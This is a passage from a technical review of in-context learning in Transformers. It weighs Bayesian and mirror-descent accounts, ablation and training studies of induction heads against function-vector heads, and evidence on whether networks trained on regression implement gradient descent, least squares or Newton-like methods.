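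The theorem also assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in training. The delimiter must not favour one concept too strongly, and the right concept must give every transition between hidden states a nonzero probability. For concepts too similar to meet the condition, Xie and colleagues still proved, under further assumptions, that the remaining error falls roughly as $1/k$. Longer examples help because their inputs also contain evidence about the task. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) rightly points out that these results have not been proved for arbitrary prompts in natural language.

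In experiments with five artificial concepts, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when training used only one concept or random transitions. It also failed on concepts absent from training, as expected of a memorising predictor. LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention, did better than Transformers. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, an LSTM scored 95.8% and the largest Transformer 84.7%. This kind of in-context learning therefore depends more on the training data than on any circuit specific to Transformers.

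### What the account predicts without describing a circuit

The main objection to the Bayesian account is that it describes the model's predictions but not the algorithm that produces them. A model could arrive at 0.84 by comparing two stored coins, applying a formula to the number of heads or using a lookup table. And if we can choose any prior after seeing the results, we can make many behaviours look Bayesian.

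A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that researchers who control the training data also fix the prior. The account then predicts which errors a network will make and how many observations it will need, and any proposed circuit has to explain both.

Feder and Urbanke tested such predictions. In one family of sequences, each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of symbols, and the two symbols followed separate Markov chains. A predictor that uses this structure has to learn only two 8 × 8 tables instead of one 64 × 64 table. At test time, Feder and Urbanke relabelled the tokens at random, which destroyed the pair structure. The training prior allows only sequences with that structure, so a Bayesian predictor should keep treating the tokens as pairs however long the sequence gets. They calculated that its loss would end up 2.237 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the true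 source. After 1,024 tokens, the gap was 2.299 bits per token for the exact Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the Transformer.

They also predicted when copying would help. Looking for earlier matches could help in sequences where the current token carried information about the next, but could only add noise in the others. To measure the benefit, they compared a Transformer trained on ordered sequences with one trained on shuffled sequences, which could learn frequencies but not copying. In one setting, the measured gain from copying was 0.263 bits per token after 64 tokens, and the Bayesian prediction was 0.262. Where order carried no information, the measured and predicted gains were both negative. The account predicts when an induction head is useful, but it doesn't explain how one works.

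Comparisons like these can also show what a network has failed to learn. In a harder version, the assignment of pairs to tokens changed with every sequence, so the network had to discover it from the prompt. The table shows the extra loss after 1,024 tokens, compared with a predictor that knew the source:

| Predictor | Extra loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Two-layer Transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
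| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer Transformers with more training (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian predictor that allows for the pairs | 0.038 |

A circuit that only counts transitions might explain the two-layer networks, but the eight-layer ones must contain something that uses the pairs. Feder and Urbanke caution that matching losses don't prove a network computes a posterior. Their networks were also small, with at most 26 million weights.

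### Inference by mirror descent

Sometimes a Bayesian update and an optimisation step are the same computation. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which each token depends on one of the previous $m$ tokens. A hidden random draw picks the token $g$ places back with probability $\lambda_g$, and a table $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the next token given the one picked. The table is the same for all sequences, so a network can store it in its weights. The mixture weights $\lambda$ change with every sequence, so the network has to infer them from the prompt. The best prediction uses their posterior mean, which has no simple formula.

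One can start by treating all $m$ places as equally likely. Let $p_g$ be the probability that the table gives to the token $y_k$ after the token $g$ places back. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y_k$ depended on that earlier token is $p_g$ as a share of the total:

$$\gamma_k(g) = \frac{p_g}{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_m}$$

Adding up this evidence over the sequence gives new mixture weights:

$$\lambda_g \;\propto\; \exp\Bigl(\eta\, m\sum_k \gamma_k(g)\Bigr)$$

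This is also one step of mirror descent with step size $\eta$. Mirror descent is a relative of gradient descent. This version multiplies the weights instead of adding to them, so they stay positive and can be rescaled to add up to one. The optimiser uses the gradient of the log-likelihood at equal weights, which is $m\sum_k\gamma_k(g)$, a sum of posterior probabilities multiplied by $m$.

D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that with $\eta = 1/(m+1)$, the step matches the posterior mean to first order, so the two nearly agree while the evidence is weak. Suppose $m = 2$, and $\pi$ gives the observed token a probability of 0.4 after the previous token and 0.1 after the one before that. The values of $\gamma$ are then 0.8 and 0.2. With a uniform prior over the mixture weights, the posterior mean of the previous token's weight is 0.600, and the mirror-descent step gives 0.599. After ten such observations,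 the posterior mean is 0.89 but the step gives 0.98. Using a smaller step size for longer sequences reduces this overshoot. Repeating the step until it converges would increase the error, because the weight would go to 1, the maximum-likelihood answer, which ignores the prior.

Three attention layers can carry out the single step. In the first, the attention scores are the logarithms of the entries in $\pi$, so the softmax produces exactly the values $\gamma$. The second layer averages these values over the sequence, which also makes the step size shrink as the sequence gets longer. The third layer turns the averages into $\lambda$ and uses them as its attention weights on the previous $m$ tokens.

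Trained three-layer Transformers had attention patterns similar to those of this construction and were about as accurate. Both fell short of the Bayesian optimum on long sequences. Five-layer networks did about as well as two steps of mirror descent, although D'Angelo and Flammarion don't claim that the networks run two steps. For the three-layer networks, at least, it makes little sense to ask whether they perform Bayesian inference or optimisation. Ridge regression is a similar case, since the solution to its optimisation problem is also the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise.

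### Tests on language models

Nobody knows the prior of a language model, so a test that works for any prior is useful. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property, which every Bayesian predictor must have if it treats the order of the data as irrelevant. If such a predictor generates some coin flips itself and adds them to the prompt, its probability of heads may change in any one case, but the average over all cases must stay the same.

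After two heads, for example, the generalising predictor gives heads a probability of 0.75. That probability rises to 0.8 if the predictor generates another head and falls to 0.6 if it generates a tail, so the average is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. The memorising predictor's average likewise stays at 0.84. If a model's average drifts, the model is learning from its own outputs, which contain no new information.

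Falck and colleagues gave 50 coin flips to several models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, and had them continue the sequence. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more of them drifted outside it. On numbers from a Gaussian distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

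That conclusion holds for Bayesian inference that ignores order. But order usually matters in the text that language models train on, and the best predictor of such text might give recent events more weight. A model that fails the martingale test could still be predicting this way.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accepted that models break the exact rule and measured how much this increases their loss. They proved that a model's average excess loss over a Bayesian predictor is the excess loss of its predictions averaged over all orders of the examples, plus the extra loss from seeing only one order. After 256 coin flips, this excess was only 0.020 bits per flip for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-weight version.

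By then, though, a Bayesian predictor and one that uses the observed frequencies make almost identical predictions. Chlon and colleagues found the models closer to the Bayesian predictor, especially on short prompts, but plain frequencies are easy to beat there because they give no probability to outcomes that haven't occurred yet. The results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues, because a small error on each prediction can build up when a model continues from its own output.

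Other experiments found larger errors. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that all their models favoured heads before seeing any flips. They then switched from a 75% coin to a 25% coin after 50 flips. Bayesian updating matched the models' predictions much better if each new flip multiplied the weight of all earlier ones by a factor $\gamma$ (unrelated to the $\gamma$ above). The best fit was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, which amounts to a memory of about eight flips, and 0.49 for Gemma-2-2B, or about two flips. A predictor with a memory of two flips can't estimate a coin's bias well, though Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight.

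They attributed most of the errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against this in *BayesBench*. They showed seven models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, 100 flips of a coin with a fixed probability of heads. The models' predictions generally moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often moved too little and those of larger models too far towards 0 or 1. A reasonably smooth prior should hardly matter after 100 flips, so the updates seem to be at fault. None of these tests covers the strongest models of 2026.

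*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsilvodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines both the answers and the internal workings of Gemma-2 9B on a task where it had to infer a traveller's preferences from earlier choices and recommend one of three flights. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed with an ideal Bayesian recommender about as often as chance. It agreed 84% of the time after fine-tuning on that recommender's answers, and 69% after fine-tuning on the traveller's actual choices.

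Probes recovered estimates of the traveller's preferences from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, and were more accurate on the model trained on Bayesian answers. Inserting a different belief into that model partly changed its recommendations, so it does use something like a posterior. But the model needed special training to do this, and the ordinary model's near-chance score suggests that pretraining alone had not taught it to make this inference.

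## Copying heads or task-encoding heads: which carry few-shot learning in language models

In the prompt "Japan: Tokyo, Peru: Lima, Kenya:", an induction head at the last colon would attend to the words after the earlier colons, "Tokyo" and "Lima", and make both more likely, although the correct answer is "Nairobi". A function-vector head may attend to the same two words, but it outputs a representation of the task, naming a country's capital, instead of copying them.

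The two accounts therefore predict different drops in performance when an experimenter removes heads. If few-shot learning is mostly copying, a model without its induction heads should do badly. If it depends on task vectors, that model should still answer "Nairobi", but a model without its function-vector heads should not. The predictions differ less for tasks with only a few possible answers, where a model can get some answers right by copying.

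### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt ran this test on 12 language models: seven from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head a prefix-matching score, using sequences of 50 random tokens repeated once, and a function-vector score, using Todd and colleagues' test with shuffled answers. They used 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to test what happened without them.

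The top 2% of heads on each score barely overlapped. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models, and the overlap was 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. This may be because both kinds of head have to find the earlier answers, and matching the separator, as in the colon example, is an easy way to do it.

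Because of this correlation, a simple ablation is misleading. Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top 1–20% of heads on each score. Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy the most, though removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads. The two effects converged as more heads were removed, but by then the two ablations were removing many of the same heads.

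They then repeated the experiment, but when removing one kind of head, they spared any that ranked in the top 2% for the other kind. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did a lot. The gap grew with the size of the model, and in the smallest one, with 70 million weights, both kinds mattered about equally.

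The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with 345 million weights or more, it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. In the smallest models, neither kind mattered more than random heads. These results account for much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues, whose ablations used the token-loss difference and covered only small models.

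The comparison is a little uneven. Yin and Steinhardt picked function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers, and induction heads for where they attend in random text. We would therefore expect function-vector heads to matter more on few-shot tasks, even new ones. The small effect of removing induction heads from the larger models is more informative, though it could be partly because other heads compensated.

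Function-vector heads may also differ in their effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads in three Pythia models by their sensitivity to the labels in the examples, and found that some make the correct answer less likely. If the top 2% include such heads, removing the whole group understates how much the helpful ones contribute.

### Earlier ablations that favoured induction heads

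Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They removed a small share of the induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to chance. The models also gained less from examples on ordinary language tasks.

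Yin and Steinhardt explain this result by saying that the experiment didn't account for heads that do both jobs. In their own first ablation, which had no exclusion rule, removing induction heads also hurt performance, but most of the damage disappeared once they spared the function-vector heads. Their explanation works well for the language tasks. It is less certain for the abstract patterns, where a task vector has little stored knowledge to trigger and matching earlier text should be more useful. Repeating the pattern tasks with the function-vector heads left in place would settle whether the explanation holds there too.

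Another limitation is that the exclusion rule spares heads that both copy and carry task information, which preserves both functions. The experiment therefore shows that induction heads *without* much task information are dispensable, but not how much the copying in the mixed heads contributes.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights and removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. In the models trained on ordinary text, accuracy on 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection fell by 22.6%, 14.6% and 19.5% respectively. Removing the same number of random heads changed accuracy by +17.0%, −4.2% and −4.0%. The 17% gain suggests that the smallest model's results are very noisy.

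These figures are weaker support for induction heads than they appear, because Sabry and Belz didn't spare function-vector heads either. Several of their tasks also involve selecting an item from a list in the prompt, which copying can help with. And because they selected heads layer by layer, they picked some even in layers that have no real induction heads. In the ordinary 1-billion-weight model, which has 30 layers, they selected at least 30 heads this way, and only 12 had a positive induction score.

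How much a model depends on induction heads also varies with how it gets its depth. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 3-billion-weight model with a looped one and with a "grown" one, which started shallow and gained depth by duplicating blocks of layers during training. Removing heads with high prefix-matching scores reduced few-shot performance more in the looped and grown models than in the ordinary one, though function-vector heads remained important. Most of the grown model's strong induction heads descended from heads that were already strong when the model was shallow. Yin and Steinhardt's result therefore applies to conventionally trained models, and the relative importance of the two kinds of head could differ in others.

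### Training a model with less reason to copy

As Barez and colleagues point out, removing an induction head from a finished model only shows whether the model needs it at that stage. To find out whether the formation of induction heads caused the few-shot ability to develop, researchers have to change the training.

Şahin and colleagues did this with the two models described earlier. They excluded the 31.7% of tokens that induction could predict from one model's loss. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the term for words that occur only once in a text.

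HAPAX suppressed copying fairly well. On random tokens repeated once, the HAPAX model's copying accuracy ended up 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Of its ten best prefix-matching heads, six made the token they should have copied less likely. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had no such effect. After 5,000 steps, copying accuracy was 93.7% with no exclusion, 93.5% with random exclusion and 13.3% with HAPAX.

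The overall few-shot scores of the two models hide large differences between kinds of task. Each prompt had five examples, and in the last two columns the examples never share the query's answer:

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
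| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

When none of the examples has the correct answer as its label, the HAPAX model scores well above the ordinary one overall, but this comparison overstates its ability to learn from examples. The sentiment task has only two labels, so when the correct one is excluded, all five examples carry the wrong one. A model that tends not to repeat text from its prompt will then be right more often, even if it has learned nothing about sentiment. On that task the HAPAX model scored 36.8% and the ordinary one 2.7%.

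The first two rows are more trustworthy because the answer hardly ever appears among the examples in tasks like translation or forming plurals, so keeping it out makes almost no difference. The HAPAX model still did better on both groups. Its lead on word forms is large. On the past tense, for example, it scored 78.2% against 55.3%.

These figures come from one training run per model, so some of the gaps could be due to chance. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs with different random seeds, on different hardware and at a different numerical precision. In those runs, both kinds of model also began to improve on the harder tasks at about the same time, after roughly 3,000 steps. In a single pair with 2.8 billion weights, HAPAX scored 25.2% on standard prompts and the ordinary model scored 23.0%. There is thus reasonably good evidence at this scale that abstract few-shot learning survives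 with much less copying, but the exact margins are uncertain.

The HAPAX model's training discouraged copying from the start, but function-vector heads still formed. Removing them hurt performance more than removing the heads with high prefix-matching scores, which matches Yin and Steinhardt's result.

Still, HAPAX left about a third of the ordinary model's copying accuracy intact. A stricter version also excluded tokens that merely resembled a repetition, so the model got no feedback on 52.5% of the text. Its copying accuracy was 89% below the ordinary model's, but its few-shot accuracy also fell, to 10.9%. This might mean that few-shot learning needs some copying, or equally that the model missed too much useful training.

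### Copying the nearest example or applying a definition

Most of these tasks draw on knowledge from training, so we can learn little from a correct answer about how the model used the prompt. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which copying leads to a different answer from following the instructions.

Each prompt invents a small language. For example, it might define the ending for "small" as *-il*, for "big" as *-or*, for "one" as *-um* and for "many" as *-nak*. It then shows three of the four combinations on made-up words:

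| Meaning | Word | Form |
|---|---|---|
| small, one | gib | gib-il-um |
| small, many | vok | vok-il-nak |
| big, one | zud | zud-or-um |
| big, many | wug | ? |

Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the endings of the nearest example, "big, one", gives *wug-or-um*. The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't answer from memory.

Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers in 17 models. Six gave at least 70% of the combined probability to the copied answer, eight gave it at most 30%, and three were in between. Size doesn't explain the difference. Pythia-12B gave the copied answer 80%, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, gave it 9%.

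Blocking attention from the answer position to particular parts of the prompt reversed which answer was more likely in each model. In Pythia-2.8B, blocking the nearest example's ending made the correct answer more likely than the copied one, raising the log of their probability ratio from −2.1 to +2.6. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the word "many" in the question made the copied answer more likely, lowering the log ratio from +8.9 to −1.5. Pythia's answer depended mostly on the similar example, while Qwen's depended mostly on what the question asked for.

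Both this experiment and Yin and Steinhardt's used Pythia models. On familiar tasks, the models' accuracy depends on function-vector heads, but on this unfamiliar one they mostly copy. A likely reason is that they didn't learn a function for this task in training. They would have to construct one from the prompt, which they can't do, so they copy from the nearest example instead.

Checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2-7B show how a model gets from one behaviour to the other. Apart from the shift in control, the times come from curves that Yang and colleagues fitted to the checkpoints:

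| Event | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Writes combinations that the prompt already shows (half of cases) | 224 billion |
| Gives the right ending for each feature separately (70% of cases) | 338 billion |
| The requested word influences the answer more than the nearest example does | 336–630 billion |
| Accuracy with four choices passes chance (25%) | about 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing form without being given choices (15% of cases) | about 3.6 trillion |

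Control shifted long before measured accuracy improved. On a second set of prompts, accuracy passed chance at 1.8 trillion tokens, so this order doesn't depend on the exact items. The order changed when short codes replaced the word endings. In that format, the model passed chance at only 143 billion tokens, before it could reliably write the combinations already shown.

Results from other training runs were mostly similar. OLMo-3-7B and Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, went through the stages in the same order. In an older OLMo run, control moved back and forth and settled only after accuracy had risen. In many runs, accuracy never rose above chance.

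Yang and colleagues tested whether copying was blocking an ability that SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, already had. They continued its training with a penalty on ten heads that favoured the copied answer, until those heads almost stopped attending to the nearest example's ending. The model still never wrote the right form, which suggests that copying was not simply getting in the way of a finished ability.

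Training on examples was much more effective. In the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, they replaced 3% of the training text with artificial documents that define endings and then use them. Within 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share fell from 82% to nearly zero, and the model wrote the correct form in 56% of cases. But when they trained five larger models on such documents, performance on other tests of combining rules did not improve overall.

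So a model has to learn to apply definitions in addition to learning to copy, and it can do so long after it learns to copy. Yang and colleagues didn't sort the heads involved into induction and function-vector heads, and no small set of heads explained most of the behaviour. Their timeline fits the idea that copying helps a model learn something better, but the order alone doesn't show that copying was necessary.

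### The case for induction heads

The simplest defence is that models need to copy. The HAPAX model scored 19.1% at picking the first of three listed words, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. A model that couldn't copy would also be much worse at predicting ordinary text, whatever its few-shot accuracy on capitals.

Copying may also be the last step of a task that a function vector specifies. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma-2 2B on patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. With no examples in the prompt, adding a function vector for the rule raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Accuracy was only 13% when the experimenters also removed nine heads that fetch the required item from the prompt, so the model still needed these heads to retrieve the item after the vector had supplied the rule.

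The same work suggests that the division between the two kinds of head is too sharp. It cites a correlation of 0.82 between function-vector heads and "symbolic induction" heads, which match abstract roles, such as "first item", rather than particular tokens, as ordinary induction heads do. Removing seven of these heads left the function vector fully effective on the pattern ABB and reduced its accuracy on ABA to 65%, roughly as one would expect if the vector mostly replaces their output. The function-induction heads found in off-by-one addition are similar. Yin and Steinhardt's test with random tokens detects only the most literal kind of matching.

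The more interesting defence of induction heads is that they help function-vector heads to form. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. In heads that changed from induction heads to function-vector heads, prefix-matching scores fell as function-vector scores rose. Few-shot accuracy also began to improve when the induction heads appeared, well before there were strong function-vector heads to explain it.

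This could plausibly happen because a head that matches separators already attends to the earlier answers. If training makes the head extract what those answers have in common instead of the words themselves, it becomes a function-vector head without having to learn which positions to attend to. Yin and Steinhardt call the stepping-stone idea a conjecture and note that it doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose prefix-matching scores were low throughout training.

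They also considered whether function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism, and whether their prefix-matching scores decline because the heads take on more varied functions. This would also explain the correlation. But it suggests that function-vector heads with little sign of induction should matter less, yet removing only those heads still reduced few-shot accuracy substantially.

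HAPAX is evidence against the stronger versions of the stepping-stone idea, because few-shot learning developed at the usual time without the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads. A few weak ones might still have been enough to start the development of function-vector heads. Sabry and Belz instead encouraged copying by mixing short repeated sequences of random tokens into the training text. At the two smaller model sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot accuracy didn't consistently improve. At 1 billion weights, the model trained only on ordinary text did better on the function tasks. Extra practice at copying evidently isn't enough to improve few-shot learning reliably, though we can't conclude much from this about whether some copying is necessary.

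To decide that, researchers would need to train several pairs of models from the same starting weights and prevent one model in each pair from ever forming induction heads. They would then compare when function-vector heads appear and how well each model does on tasks whose answers can't be copied.

Induction heads are hard to prevent. Şahin and colleagues penalised the usual attention pattern, but the model learned to copy by attending one position further along. When they reset the weights of every head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3, the model developed three times as many induction heads as usual.

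Changing the training text looks more promising. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that whether these heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur and how reliably the first predicts the second. Training on text with rare or unreliable repetitions might therefore prevent them altogether. Şahin and colleagues also cite work by Wang and Murfet, who could prevent induction heads from forming in a model with 3 million weights by changing how much different tokens counted in training.

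The other model in each pair would need text altered to a similar degree but with its repetitions intact. If function-vector heads still appeared on time in a model that copied no better than chance, the stepping-stone idea would be wrong, at least for models of that size. If they appeared late or not at all, the lack of repetition could have held them back for a reason other than the missing induction heads. To test this, the researchers would need another run in which they transplanted working induction heads into the model early in training and checked whether function-vector heads then appeared on time.

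## Which algorithm Transformers trained on regression actually run

Few algorithms are plausible for regression, and each has a formula. Researchers can therefore calculate what each one would predict on a given prompt and see which comes closest to a trained network's predictions. Language tasks are harder to study this way, because nobody can list all the ways a model might get from "Kenya:" to "Nairobi".

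Garg, Tsipras and colleagues set up the standard test in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). They trained Transformers from scratch on prompts of inputs and function values, $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2)$ and so on, with a new random function for every prompt. At each input, the network predicts the function's value from the pairs before it. In the linear case, $f(x) = w\cdot x$, the inputs have 20 entries and a prompt has up to 40 pairs. Without noise, 20 pairs are normally enough to work out $w$ exactly. These networks can only do well by learning from the examples in the prompt, whereas a language model picks up that ability while predicting text, so results from this test don't automatically apply to language models.

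### One linear layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues also tested whether training produces their construction for performing a gradient step in one attention layer. They trained a single layer of linear self-attention on linear regression, with each input and its target in the same token, and compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent.

The two had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. They also had the same sensitivities, meaning that a small change to the query changed both predictions in the same way. For a linear predictor, the sensitivities are the weights it has inferred from the prompt, so comparing them is a stricter test than comparing losses. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues also averaged the trained matrices with the hand-chosen ones, after correcting for differences in scale that don't affect the output. The averaged network worked about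 as well as the originals.

This is good evidence that the two networks use the same algorithm and don't just behave similarly, because averaging the weights of networks that do the same job in different ways usually produces one that does it badly. But Mahankali and colleagues proved that one gradient step is the best such a layer can do on this data, so the experiment doesn't show what a network with more options would do.

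### Deeper networks and GD++

Trained networks with more layers matched plain gradient descent less closely. They had lower losses than the same number of gradient steps, and their sensitivities no longer matched those of gradient descent. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues got a close match again with GD++, in which each layer updates the targets as before and also replaces each input $x_j$ with $(I - \gamma S)\,x_j$, where $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$.

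The matrix $S$ describes how strongly the inputs vary in each direction, and hence how curved the loss is. Suppose these strengths lie between 1 and 4. One gradient step with the best step size, 0.4, leaves at most 60% of the error in any direction. A second step leaves at most 36% with the same step size, or 22% with the best pair of step sizes. If the first layer also transforms the inputs with $\gamma = 0.1$, the strengths end up between 0.81 and 1.48. A larger step size then works fairly well in every direction, and at most 18% of the original error remains after the second step.

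For softmax attention, the sensitivities came close to those of gradient descent but didn't match them exactly.

GD++ was not a standard method, and it has an extra adjustable number, $\gamma$, so one can reasonably object that researchers kept changing the algorithm until it fitted. But adjusting a few numbers can't easily make an algorithm match a network's predictions and sensitivities on new prompts. Ahn and colleagues also arrived at the same update by analysing the training loss.

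A bigger problem is that the label "preconditioned gradient descent" may follow from the architecture. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved that each layer of a linear Transformer maintains the weights of an implicit regression model and can be interpreted as a variant of preconditioned gradient descent. If that holds for every such layer, finding preconditioned gradient descent in a trained one tells us very little, and we need to know which variant training selects. Vladymyrov and colleagues found that networks trained on prompts with different amounts of noise had learned an unfamiliar method that used momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one, and rescaled its updates according to the noise.

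### How depth and noise change the predictions

Akyürek and colleagues tested networks closer to ordinary Transformers, with softmax attention, MLPs and separate tokens for inputs and targets. Their main network had 16 layers and learned from noiseless examples with 8-dimensional inputs. Its predictions were very close to those of least squares for almost any number of examples, and much further from those of nearest-neighbour methods or a single gradient step.

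With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. If the inputs had length 2 and the only example was (1, 0) → 2, the weights (2, 5) would fit as well as (2, 0). Least squares conventionally returns the shortest vector, (2, 0), and the network's predictions matched those of the shortest vector. The shortest vector is also the best guess under Bayes' rule, because the training weights came from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero.

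When the targets are noisy, the Bayes-optimal predictor is ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the task weights. For every combination of $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ that Akyürek and colleagues tried, ridge regression matched the network best when it used this penalty.

The number of layers mattered too, even without noise:

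| Layers | Closest predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, but a poor fit |
| 2–4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

The poor fit with one layer probably comes from the token format. A single attention layer can't first join each input to its target and then compare that input with the query, just as a one-layer model can't form an induction head. The middle row is also less informative than it looks, because ridge regression and an iterative solver that stops early both shrink the weights most in directions where the inputs vary little. A network with two to four layers might therefore be running only the first steps of the method that deeper networks complete.

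Akyürek and colleagues say that these comparisons explain the network only at Marr's computational level. To learn more about the algorithm, they trained probes on a network that solved problems with inputs of length 4. The probes could recover $\sum_i x_i y_i$ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. The probes were much worse at recovering $\sum_i x_i y_i$ from a control network, which was trained on a single fixed weight vector and so did not need to learn from its prompt.

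These results suggest that the network builds up a regression solution in stages. They don't show which solver it uses, because gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all use $\sum_i x_i y_i$ to compute the weights. The hand-built constructions store both this sum and the weights in a form that a linear probe could read, but nonlinear probes worked best on the trained network, so it must at least encode them differently.

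### Newton's method

Least squares requires the inverse of $S$, since the solution is $S^{-1}\sum_i x_iy_i$. The iterative version of Newton's method finds this inverse using only multiplication and subtraction. It starts from a rough guess $M_0$ and repeats

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k \sum_i x_i y_i$$

For example, if $S$ is the single number 4, the inverse is 0.25. Starting from 0.1, the method gives 0.16 and then 0.2176. The share of the error that remains is $1 - M_kS$, which goes from 0.6 to 0.36 to 0.1296. It squares at each step because

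$$1 - (2M_k - M_k^2S)\,S = (1 - M_kS)^2$$

Gradient descent with a fixed step size instead multiplies the error by the same factor each time. If one gradient step has reduced the error to 0.6 of its original size, $k$ further gradient steps reduce it to $0.6^{\,k+1}$, while $k$ Newton steps from the same point reduce it to $0.6^{\,2^k}$:

| Further steps | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
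| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.00028 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.00000008 |

Gradient descent would need 31 more steps to get as far as Newton's method does in five. Once both methods have converged, their predictions are indistinguishable, but the methods can still be told apart by how fast the error falls from layer to layer.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, measured that rate in a 12-layer softmax Transformer trained on Garg and colleagues' linear task. They froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each layer to get a prediction from it. For each layer, they then looked for the number of Newton steps and the number of gradient steps that produced errors most similar to those of the layer's prediction.

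From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton steps. The number of gradient steps needed to match the layers grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The last few layers had practically reached the least-squares solution.

Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder by giving the inputs a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, with new directions for every prompt. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps, but the Transformer still matched 21 Newton steps, as it had on the easier data. This is strong evidence that these networks don't run plain gradient descent. It also counts against gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner, because no single matrix can correct for directions that keep changing.

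The case for Newton's method in particular is weaker. BFGS, another method that uses the curvature of the loss, matched the layers similarly, so Fu and colleagues claim only that Transformers approximate "some second-order method". They also proved that a Transformer can perform $k$ Newton steps with $k + 8$ layers, but a 12-layer network built that way would perform four steps, not 21. The trained network must be doing something more efficient than this.

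The comparison does show that architecture matters. LSTMs trained on the same task didn't improve from layer to layer, and they fitted recent examples better than early ones. This made them more like online gradient descent, which processes one example at a time.

### Whether this is still gradient descent

The formula $w_k = M_k\sum_i x_iy_i$ is itself a single gradient step from zero, preconditioned by $M_k$, so a defender of the gradient-descent account can argue that the network uses most of its layers to improve the preconditioner.

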